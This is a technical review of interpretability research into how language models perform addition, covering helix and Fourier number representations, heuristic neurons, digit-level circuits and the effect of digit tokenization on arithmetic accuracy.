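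| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, without remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the real vector's effect, compared with 73% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. PCA is a demanding baseline because it keeps the nine directions that preserve the most variation. The helix did worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation, so GPT-J's number vectors must contain something the helix leaves out.

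Removing the line made little difference, and Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a sign that addition relies mainly on the circles. But the test is weak evidence about the line, because the period-100 circle already gives every operand from 0 to 99 its own position, and one of that circle's two directions overlaps with the line.

Overfitting is unlikely to explain these results. The helix still beat PCA when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. Removing the helix's directions from an operand's vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

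The helix result goes further than the earlier Fourier finding. Zhou and colleagues had filtered out waves and shown that a fine-tuned model needs them. The helix researchers replaced the operand's entire vector with a short formula and kept most of its effect, in a model without fine-tuning. But the formula covers a narrow range of numbers. The first PCA direction jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, and they tested only numbers that fit in one token.

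### From two helices to the answer

When attention brings both operands to the last position, their vectors add together in the residual stream. If both arrive along the same directions, this is enough to add their positions on the line. It does not add their angles, because cos x + cos y is not cos(x + y). Some non-linear step has to build the circles for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose the following sequence for GPT-J, whose 28 layers they number from 0:

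1. The model forms a helix for each operand at that operand's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few heads, turn that helix into logits.

To study the copying step, the researchers patched attention heads in groups. Patching 20 of the 448 heads recovered 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. They sorted these 20 heads by which helices their outputs resembled and by whether the heads affected the logits directly or through later layers. Eleven carried the operands' helices, five carried the answer's helix, and four carried both. When they replaced each head's output with the matching helices, the 20 heads kept nearly 80% of their combined effect.

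At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b described the activations at the last position better than 27 PCA directions did. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs recovered 95% of the effect of patching all of them. Up to layer 18, the MLPs' outputs increasingly resembled the helix for a + b and affected the logits mainly through later layers. From layer 19, more of their effect on the logits was direct. This agrees with the earlier causal trace by Stolfo and colleagues, which placed the key MLPs of the same model around layer 20, but it divides the MLPs' computation into two stages.

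The researchers also modelled the input to individual neurons, before the non-linear function, as

N(a, b) = Σₜ [ cₜ·t + Σ_T c_(T,t) cos(2π(t − d_(T,t))/T) ]

where t runs over a, b and a + b, and T over the four periods. The constants c and d differ from neuron to neuron. About 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly, with all the others fixed at their averages. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with the formula's values preserved roughly 75% of that performance. Terms in a and b dominated before layer 19, and terms in a + b dominated afterwards. All these percentages come from separate experiments, so they don't show how well GPT-J would add with every approximation in place at once.

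### Is it the Clock algorithm?

The patching experiments are causal evidence about what the vectors contain, because changing either an operand's helix or the sum's helix changes the answer. The peaks in the spectrum and the PCA line are only correlational evidence. Fu and colleagues later showed that such peaks can occur in models that cannot use them.

There is no comparable evidence that GPT-J gets from the operands to the sum by adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities from modular addition, but could not find that calculation in the model. They inferred the Clock algorithm because two operand helices go in and the helix for their sum comes out. The Pizza algorithm could produce the same result, and so could many neurons that each respond to certain combinations of operands and together move the vector to the right place. The researchers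 acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the model uses.

They also found that, although the operand helices passed the patching test in all three models, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia. They attribute this to Llama's gated MLPs, which can multiply two signals together, and think Llama probably adds in a modified way.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If forgotten carries caused the low answers, those answers should be more common when the units digits add up to at least 10, but a statistical test found no significant difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat this as ruling out carrying errors, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a null result. They have better evidence for their alternative explanation, a flaw in the conversion to logits. GPT-J's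 logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the answer also get high scores. The logits also slope downwards, so the lower of the two numbers tends to score higher.

### How Llama combines the operands

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues reported a candidate for the missing step in Llama-3.1-8B, the model where the sum's helix had the weakest effect. The candidate is a set of 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP that fall into groups by period. Feucht and colleagues class the helix study with earlier work that described the geometry of numbers without showing how a model computes with it. That gives too little credit to the patching tests, but it is fair about how the sum is built.

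Each neuron in a gated MLP computes two values from the residual stream, passes one through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by the other. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons had one value that depended mainly on the starting hour and another that depended mainly on the number of hours to add. In one neuron, the first value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Multiplying the values makes the neuron respond to a combination of the two numbers.

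Each neuron then scales its own fixed vector by its response and adds it to the residual stream. For "four hours after 18:00", the vectors from the period-5 neurons add up to one that points roughly at 22's place on the period-5 circle. Its angle represents the sum, as the Clock algorithm requires, but the model produces it by adding the outputs of several specialized neurons rather than by using the trigonometric identities directly.

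The researchers measured how much depends on these neurons by setting them to zero, reversing their signs, or switching off all the other neurons in the layer 18 MLP. The table gives Llama's accuracy, with the calendar and clock questions limited to offsets of one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 left on | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
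| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

This is strong causal evidence that the neurons matter for all four tasks. They are only part of the mechanism, since Llama still got 24.1% of additions right without them, compared with 0.5% by chance. With only the 28 neurons left on, most of the extra errors involved two large operands, so the group probably lacks some neurons with long periods.

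The evidence for how the operands combine is weakest for plain addition. None of the 28 neurons separated the two operands in that task. Just before the layer 18 MLP, the researchers could swap one operand without disturbing the other in only 62% to 64% of additions, compared with at least 93% of questions about months, weekdays and hours.

On the whole, these results support the circular part of the helix and add periods of 20 and 50 to it. They do not test the linear part, because the probes covered only sines and cosines. The confusion of 14 with 114 in copied sums is a hint that the linear part may matter little at this point in Llama, since a usable linear part should have prevented it.

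The work of Feucht and colleagues also shows the risk of inferring how a model computes from the shape of its representations. Although Llama adds months in base 10, it arranges them in a circle of 12 at the month's own token. The probes could not reliably find that circle at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum had appeared in layer 18. Rotation around a circle would also not explain why Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the answer ran past December. Even when Llama gave the wrong month, copying its internal sum into an addition prompt produced the correct number (30 for twenty months after October, for example) in 63% of attempts. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

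Weekdays don't seem to have a fixed numbering. Monday behaved like 5 when the researchers copied sums between tasks, but their steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Steering also worked better on average than on individual prompts, and it largely failed on "three months after January". The researchers studied only one model and don't claim that others work the same way.

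### When every digit is a token

The helix formula describes a whole number in one token, so it does not directly apply to models that split numbers into digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that such models must do extra work to combine the digits. In a June 2026 paper, Wen and colleagues studied one such model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They examined the final layer as the model produced the fifth digit of the answer.

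They mapped these vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The map had ten clusters, one for each output digit, and within each cluster the points separated by incoming carry (0, 1 or 2). Sums with the same column total formed a path from one cluster to the next. For example, if the column total ends in 3, the path runs through the clusters for output digits 3, 4 and 5 as the carry increases. Position along a path followed the carry potential, and wrong answers lay mostly in the gaps between clusters. The same ordering appeared in the original 2,560 dimensions, so the map did not create it.

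Wen and colleagues then pushed individual vectors along one of these paths. Vectors near a boundary switched to the neighbouring digit after a small push, while those deep inside a cluster needed a larger one. This is causal evidence, but only about the last step, because the push came just before the conversion to logits. It moved a vector towards the average vector for cases in which the model answers 5, so a switch to 5 is unsurprising.

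They present their account as a refinement of the helix. In their map, the digits 0 and 9 lie far apart with no path between them, whereas a circle with period 10 would make them neighbours. They interpret this as a helix that does not close. However, they did not fit the helix formula, and any open curve would keep 0 and 9 apart. The final layer also has to separate the ten possible output digits, whatever shape the digits form in earlier layers. Their results are therefore compatible with the helix but do not test it.

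They add an account of carrying, which the helix study hardly addresses. They estimate that the noise in Qwen3-4B's carry potential grows from about 0.05 when adding three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. They used this account to correct the model's digits, with one probe for the last digit of the column total and another for the carry potential, replacing any digit that was inconsistent with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. Replacing each digit with the prediction of a probe trained on correct digits did nearly as well, at 89.13% and 30.0%, so the geometry contributed little to the gain. Another test is more informative about the cause of the errors. When the two probes chose the digit on a stricter rule, accuracy was 86.7%. It rose to 90.5% with the true column total and to 96.0%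 with the true carry.

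## The bag of heuristics and digit-by-digit circuits

The Fourier and helix accounts both describe addition as one procedure that works the same way for every pair of numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) argued that language models have no such procedure and instead add with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of neurons that each apply a simple rule. One neuron might respond when the answer lies between 240 and 270, another when it has a 6 in the tens place. Each rule slightly raises the logits of many candidate answers, and the correct one usually ends up with the highest logit because the most rules support it.

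### Locating the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning or worked examples. The questions covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with operands from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in one token. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They used activation patching, as Stolfo and colleagues had, but applied it to individual attention heads as well as MLP layers.

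In Llama-3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition. One in layer 16 copies the first operand to the last token, one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. From layer 16 on, a probe could read the correct answer at the last token. These findings match the earlier causal trace of GPT-J, in which attention delivers the operands and later MLP layers produce the answer.

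To check that they had found the important components, the researchers replaced the output of every other component with its average and computed a score called faithfulness:

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, and "nothing" means a model with every component's output replaced by its average. F was 0.97 for addition and averaged 0.96 over the four operations. The researchers describe this as 96% of the model's performance, but F is calculated from logits and doesn't measure how often the model answers correctly. If the correct answer's logit is 97% of the highest one, the model still gives a different answer.

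They then divided the MLP layers into neurons, using the fact that an MLP layer's output is a sum:

output = Σₙ hₙvₙ

Here hₙ is how strongly neuron n responds to the question, and vₙ is a fixed vector. The neuron adds hₙvₙ to the residual stream. Applying the unembedding matrix to vₙ shows which numbers' logits the neuron raises. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation.

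### Sorting the neurons by rule

For each of these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues plotted the response to every pair of operands. Many plots showed recognizable patterns, which the researchers sorted into types. Range neurons respond when an operand or the answer lies in a certain interval. Remainder neurons respond when an operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a number such as 5. Pattern neurons respond to particular digits in particular places. Other neurons respond when the operands are identical, and one of these raises the logit of 0 in subtraction. In division, some neurons raise the logits of a few unrelated answers.

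Neurons that respond to a single operand often do not raise the logits of suitable answers, and seem instead to supply information to later layers. Neurons that respond to a combination of both operands can directly raise the logits of the right answers.

The researchers matched neurons to rules automatically. If a rule applied to k questions, they took the k questions that activated a neuron most and checked how many fitted the rule. They counted the neuron as a match if at least 60% did, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule. This threshold is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. About half of all operands are even, for example, so a neuron with no connection to even numbers would score about 50% by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they could only define rules that people recognize.

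### Four rules for 47 + 217

Some of the neurons the researchers list for Llama-3-8B respond to patterns found in 47 + 217 = 264. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 responds to answers from 240 to 270. Neuron 2919 in the same layer responds to answers with a 6 in the tens place. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 47 and 217 do. The sum of two such operands always leaves a remainder of 4, so later neurons could use this to favour answers with that remainder. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found a neuron in layer 19 of the same model that responds to even answers, which would include 264.

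The table gives each rule one point, although the real weights differ.

| Candidate | From 240 to 270 | 6 in the tens place | Remainder 4 after division by 5 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 263 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 264 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 269 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 364 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No other number satisfies all four rules. Real neurons follow such rules only roughly. For example, neuron 9208 raises 250 to 259 the most, so it supports 254 more strongly than 264, and other neurons have to compensate.

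### Removing the rules

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues set the neurons for each rule to zero, one rule at a time. On questions to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It generally fell less on other questions. They say accuracy didn't fall further because the neurons fail to respond to some questions that fit their rule, and because several other rules support the same answer.

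In a second, more convincing test, the researchers listed the rules that applied for each question and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. In all four models, this hurt performance far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The rule labels alone were therefore enough to predict which neurons a given question depends on. This is good evidence that the labels describe something real about the neurons, although a more orderly description of the same neurons may still exist.

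Llama-3-8B answered 97% of the additions correctly, so the rules can work well. GPT-J answered 23% correctly, down from 80.5% in the helix study, and Pythia-6.9B answered 30%, down from 77.2%. The helix study used operands no larger than 99.

To find out why the method fails, the researchers compared 50 questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The failed questions had more matching neurons on average, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that too few rules applied to them, but together these neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less. The researchers conclude that the errors come from weak support for the right answer, not from missing rules. This does not explain much, since a wrong answer always means that some other number had a higher logit.

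They also examined how the rules develop, using copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000, the earliest copy that did arithmetic well, to the final step, 143,000. The final set of rule neurons formed gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would remain to the end accounted on average for 79% of the rules' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage.

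So the analysis found no sign of one method replacing another, unlike in the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where a wave-based circuit replaced memorized answers. But the analysis could have missed a change before step 23,000, and the model was still poor at addition when its training ended.

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture rather than adjustments to a finished model's activations, but they did not propose a particular fix. They also cautioned that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

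### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method, which replaces a model's MLP layers with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. This component's units, called features, often respond to one recognizable property. An attribution graph shows how the features influence one another on a particular prompt.

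For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path is exact but covers only the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for answers ending in 5. When the paths combine, the rough estimate is enough to choose the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

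When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying step, so the model's explanation is poor evidence of how it adds. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

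The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text without any explicit sum. In one citation, the volume number was 36 and the journal had begun around 1960, so the year of the volume was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which shows that the feature influences the answer. The rest of the graph is less certain, because it describes an approximation of the model.

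The trace has much in common with the bag of heuristics. It contains range rules and last-digit rules, and the feature for 6 + 9 acts like a memorized entry in an addition table. But the rules in the trace apply in a definite order and serve different functions, whereas Nikankin and colleagues described an unordered combination of heuristics.

### Reading the digits of a number

The exact path in Claude 3.5 Haiku deals only with the last digit. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) argued that models represent every digit of a number separately. The argument starts from the pattern of errors. When Llama-3-8B added seven numbers totaling up to 1,000, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

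The model also had to say which of two numbers was larger, in pairs that differed by a single digit. If the model compared sizes, it should have found 121 and 821 easier to compare than 121 and 122. But a larger gap gave no clear advantage. The model was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed.

Levy and Geva then trained a probe for each digit to recover it as one of ten positions on a circle. On numbers not seen in training, the probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Probes using most other bases did so less than 20% of the time. A probe that treated the whole number as one of 2,000 positions on a circle was right less than 1% of the time. The result does not depend on whether the tokenizer separates the digits, since Mistral's does and Llama's does not.

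High probe accuracy, however, supports the helix account about as well as it supports separately stored digits. The circle for the last digit is a wave with period 10. A wave with period 100 advances by 3.6° with each number, so ten numbers with the same tens digit, such as 40 to 49, cover an arc of 32.4°. The next arc starts at 50, so the two don't overlap. If there is little enough noise, a probe could read the tens digit from this wave alone.

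To test whether the model uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama-3-8B prompts such as "375+0=" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7 should turn it into a 2 and change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 15% of attempts when the hundreds digit was moved, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were at least close to the target.

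These rates are low, but far above the rate of less than 1% for a similar change along a straight line. Levy and Geva accept that the model may also represent numbers in other ways, or may have passed some information on before the layer they changed.

### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

Even if a model stores a number's digits separately, it may not add them separately, so Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons that compute individual digits of the answer. They gave models three-digit addition problems without carries and calculated a Fisher score for each neuron at each digit position. The score is high when a neuron responds similarly to problems with the same digits in that position, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and differently to other problems. They then grouped the high-scoring neurons for each position.

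They then copied one group's activations from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the groups are independent, copying the units group's activations from the second sum into the first should give 573. The table shows how often the answer changed in exactly the intended way, using the score threshold that worked best for each group.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
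|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models have tokens for whole three-digit numbers, so this separation did not come from the tokenizer. It was not perfect. In Llama-3-8B, copying the units group added 31 percentage points to the probability of the intended answer, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer with both the units and the tens changed.

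The groups were also very large. In Llama-3-8B, they included about 60% of the neurons in each MLP layer on average, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Many of the neurons in a group probably reflect a digit but do little to produce it.

Baeumel and colleagues next tested whether the units group holds the carry as well as the digit. They copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if the group holds both, and 572 if it holds only the digit. Across 200 such pairs, the answer without the carry gained much more probability. Copying the tens group gave a similar result for carries into the hundreds. A separate mechanism therefore seems to handle carries, but the study did not identify it.

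This result is hard to explain if the model only combines a last digit with a rough size, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do. Of the two numbers that end in 2, 582 is closer to the original 578, so that method would slightly favour 582. But the reported averages also include pairs where the uncarried answer is closer. Sorting the pairs by distance would make the result a useful test of the two-path account.

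The results differed for Gemma-2-9B, which writes one digit at a time. As it produced the hundreds digit, the hundreds group contained 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer after the operands arrived. The tens group was smaller and mainly in layers 28 to 31, and there was no units group. This fits *The Lookahead Limitation*, in which three of the same researchers had argued that such models look only one column ahead for a carry.

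### Sums in symbols, words and code

These studies all used sums written in symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the same neurons also work in word problems and Python code. They used three Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In each format, they ranked neurons by how much they affected the answer, then kept those near the top in all three.

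Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged arithmetic in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, selecting about 100 to 500 top-ranked neurons per layer from each format produced a shared set that was enough to nearly restore normal performance. This test left attention and the earlier layers intact.

The researchers also took questions that a model answered correctly in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

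Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from its activation, not from a different circuit. The second part goes beyond the evidence. They copied activations at the last token, from layers where the correct answer becomes readable. Those activations may already have contained the answer, in which case the original mistake could have happened anywhere earlier.

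The rule labels were less stable across formats than the neurons. The researchers classified the shared neurons of Llama-3-8B separately in each of the three formats. For addition, only 53.9% had exactly the same set of rule types in all three, and the average for the four operations was 30.6%. Partial agreement was much higher, and well above chance. A label such as "range neuron" describes part of what a neuron does, and the rest can depend on how the question is written.

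In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) reached a similar conclusion by tracing connections between attention heads and MLP layers in five models. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" resembled the one for the same calculation in number words, and was less like the one for spelling out the expression without calculating it. Circuits for grammar and word meaning were largely separate from both.

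Kisako and colleagues asked models which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. Neither the circuit for answering this question nor the circuit for calculating the result could fully do the other's task. They suggest that the models may use a bag of heuristics rather than work through an expression step by step. They did not examine individual neurons, so this remains a guess.

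### Where the accounts overlap

Much of the apparent conflict between rules and waves comes from the level of description. Suppose a neuron responds with strength 1 when the answer n leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5, and with strength 0 otherwise. Its response repeats every five numbers, so it is exactly a sum of waves:

response(n) = ⅕ [1 + 2 cos(2π(n − 4)/5) + 2 cos(4π(n − 4)/5)]

The two cosines have periods of 5 and 2.5, both of which Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. The response of a neuron for a particular last digit also repeats, every ten numbers, and that of a neuron for a tens digit repeats every hundred. A range neuron corresponds to long waves or to the straight line of the helix. Researchers will see a rule when they plot one neuron's response and waves when they take the Fourier transform of many neurons' combined output.

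The periodic rules were common among the neurons that Naganna and colleagues labeled. Of the shared neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B, 808 matched a digit pattern in the answer and 596 matched a remainder, compared with 387 for a range, though a neuron can have several labels. Nikankin and colleagues argued that many of the rules rely on Fourier features, but that these features are only part of the mechanism.

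The digit groups also overlap with the rules. Baeumel and colleagues examined the highest-scoring neurons in each of Llama-3-8B's digit groups and found many that follow simple rules. The neuron for even answers belongs to the units group, and a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group. They suggest that the rules may be parts of larger digit circuits. The inspection was small and done by eye, but the overlap makes sense, since whether a number is even depends only on its last digit.

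Some neurons do not easily fit the helix formula, which has no wave with a period of 8. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction neuron that responds strongly to answers divisible by 8, including 192, 384, 576 and 768.

### One procedure or many rules

The accounts still disagree about how the model adds two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that it uses a form of the Clock algorithm, which adds angles in the same way for every pair of numbers. In a bag of heuristics, different neurons handle different combinations of numbers, and nothing guarantees that they cover every case.

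At the level of single neurons, the evidence favours rules. Rule neurons miss some of the questions they should respond to, and removing them reduces accuracy most on the sums they match. The helix study did not find the trigonometric calculation that the Clock algorithm requires. But the rules are more organized than the word "bag" suggests. Baeumel and colleagues' swaps changed one digit at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found specialized neurons whose outputs added up to the correct angle on questions about hours, so a set of rules can produce the same result as the Clock algorithm.

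Further ablations are unlikely to settle the question, because removing a neuron for one combination of digits would hurt accuracy on sums with those digits under either explanation. A better experiment would be to train a model on addition but leave out every sum in which one number ends in 1 or 6 and the other in 4 or 9. The model would still see all these digits in other sums, so it could learn where each one belongs on the circle with period 5.

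On that circle, 1 and 6 sit at 72°, and 4 and 9 sit at 288°. A model that adds angles would get 360°, a full turn, and correctly identify the answer as a multiple of 5, even though it had never seen such a pair. A model that depends on a separate rule for each combination would have no rule for these. It should get the size of the answer roughly right but often miss the last digit.

Researchers would have to train the model on addition problems alone, because text from the internet contains many of the sums they need to leave out. Fu and colleagues' addition-only models with three-digit tokens would be a good starting point, because they developed clear waves. In these models, researchers would have to leave out the combinations at the end of every token, not just at the end of the whole number.

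## Splitting numbers into digits or three-digit chunks

Before training a language model, engineers choose which strings of digits will be single tokens. This determines whether "457" enters the model as one vector or three, and whether the model writes a three-digit answer in one step or three. In the first large models, the number tokens came from a general compression method. Later developers wrote separate rules for splitting numbers into tokens.

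### Numbers in byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a data-compression algorithm from 1994, builds a vocabulary of tokens from a large sample of text. It starts with every character as a token. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token and counts again, until the vocabulary reaches a set size (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3). To split new text, the tokenizer repeats the same merges in the same order. A string of digits therefore becomes a token if it appears often enough in the sample, regardless of its value.

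Tokenizers can split numbers irregularly. Singh and Strouse checked which three-digit strings have their own token in GPT-3's vocabulary. Nearly all multiples of 10 do, but they found no clear pattern among the rest. For example, 710 may be one token and 711 two. Four-digit numbers are split in several ways. *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* (2023) gives an example from RoBERTa's tokenizer, which keeps 520 as one token but splits 521 into 5 and 21.

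A model with such a tokenizer cannot learn one rule for the hundreds digit, because that digit is sometimes a whole token and sometimes part of one. The blog post *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) argues that the model has to relearn the rules of arithmetic for different splits, with more data for some splits than others, and to memorize many sums involving the common numbers that have their own tokens.

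### The move to regular tokens

Researchers first worked around the problem by changing how they wrote the numbers. In February 2021, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin compared several written forms in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*. In the most successful one, a marker after each digit gave its place value, so 32 became "3 10e1 2". With these markers, a model learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits accurately. It did not learn rules that worked for numbers of every length, however many parameters or training examples it had. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that subword tokenizers, such as BPE, and positional encodings might both need improvement.

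Later that year, Nye and colleagues taught models to write out their working on a "scratchpad". They formatted numbers so that every digit became a separate token, according to Singh and Strouse.

Some model builders then put the separation into the tokenizer. Google's PaLM (2022), Meta's first two Llama models (2023) and Mistral (2023) gave each digit its own token. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it cuts longer numbers into groups of three from the left. Claude 2.1 (2023) and the first OLMo (2024) still used plain BPE for numbers.

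The papers that introduced PaLM and LLaMA mention the digit split without giving a reason for it. Singh and Strouse note that it resembles the formatting Nye and colleagues used, but the resemblance does not show that one influenced the other. OpenAI does not appear to have explained its three-digit tokens either. Singh and Strouse found the rule in a parameter of the company's tokenizer code and suggest that it was chosen for compression. Longer tokens fit more numbers into the same amount of training and reduce the number of tokens needed to write each one.

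A smaller project, *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks*, explained that it split numbers into digits because BPE treats similar numbers inconsistently, and it cited a 2019 study by Wallace and colleagues. That study used probes to compare how well different embeddings represent numbers. According to *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), character-based embeddings did better than BERT's subword embeddings. So one early argument for digit tokens drew on research into models' internal vectors. But the probes tested what the embeddings contained, not how a model adds, and they predate all the accounts of waves, helices and heuristics.

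### Cutting from the left or from the right

Three-digit chunks cut from the left can misalign an answer with its addends, as in 457 + 545 = 1002, a problem that single digits avoid. Take the longer sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. From the left, the chunks are

830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36

and from the right they are

8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536.

In 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536, cutting from the right makes each answer token the sum of the two tokens in the same place: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In other sums, a carry may add 1. Cutting from the left breaks this correspondence. The first token of each number, plus a carry, gives 830 + 352 + 1 = 1183, but the first answer token holds only 118. The next answer token, 315, combines the remaining 3 with the first two digits of 153, which is what 208 + 945 leaves after the carry.

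In a February 2024 paper, Singh and Strouse measured how much this matters. They gave OpenAI's models 90 addition problems, ten for each pairing of seven-, eight- and nine-digit numbers, with between one and eight worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's interface accepted text rather than tokens, so they controlled the chunks by adding commas to the numbers, as in 8,302,080. No token in the vocabulary combines digits and commas, so each comma forces a break.

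| Model from March 2023 | Worked examples | Chunks from the left | Chunks from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 68.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

With commas, GPT-4 made one mistake in 90 problems. But commas change more than how a number is split into chunks, so Singh and Strouse tested two other explanations. One was that the models might do better with commas because people normally write large numbers that way. When Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed much the same.

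Commas also add tokens, which give a model more steps in which to compute. To test whether this explained the accuracy gap, the researchers put separators at the left-to-right boundaries (830,208,0), which produced as many tokens as normal commas. They also added spaces around the plus and equals signs, which lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to as many as 240, close to the comma version's 247. Neither change closed the gap. The misplaced separators often lowered accuracy, and GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of a number, as if to complete the last group.

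### The error at the fourth digit

GPT-3.5 made most of its left-to-right errors when the answer was longer than both addends, as it is in 8302080 + 3529456. To study these cases, Singh and Strouse wrote 1,300 more problems, 100 for each of 13 combinations of lengths. The 8.25% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from the 400 problems whose answers were longer than both addends. Apart from two malformed answers, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, and sometimes the fifth, sixth or seventh was wrong as well.

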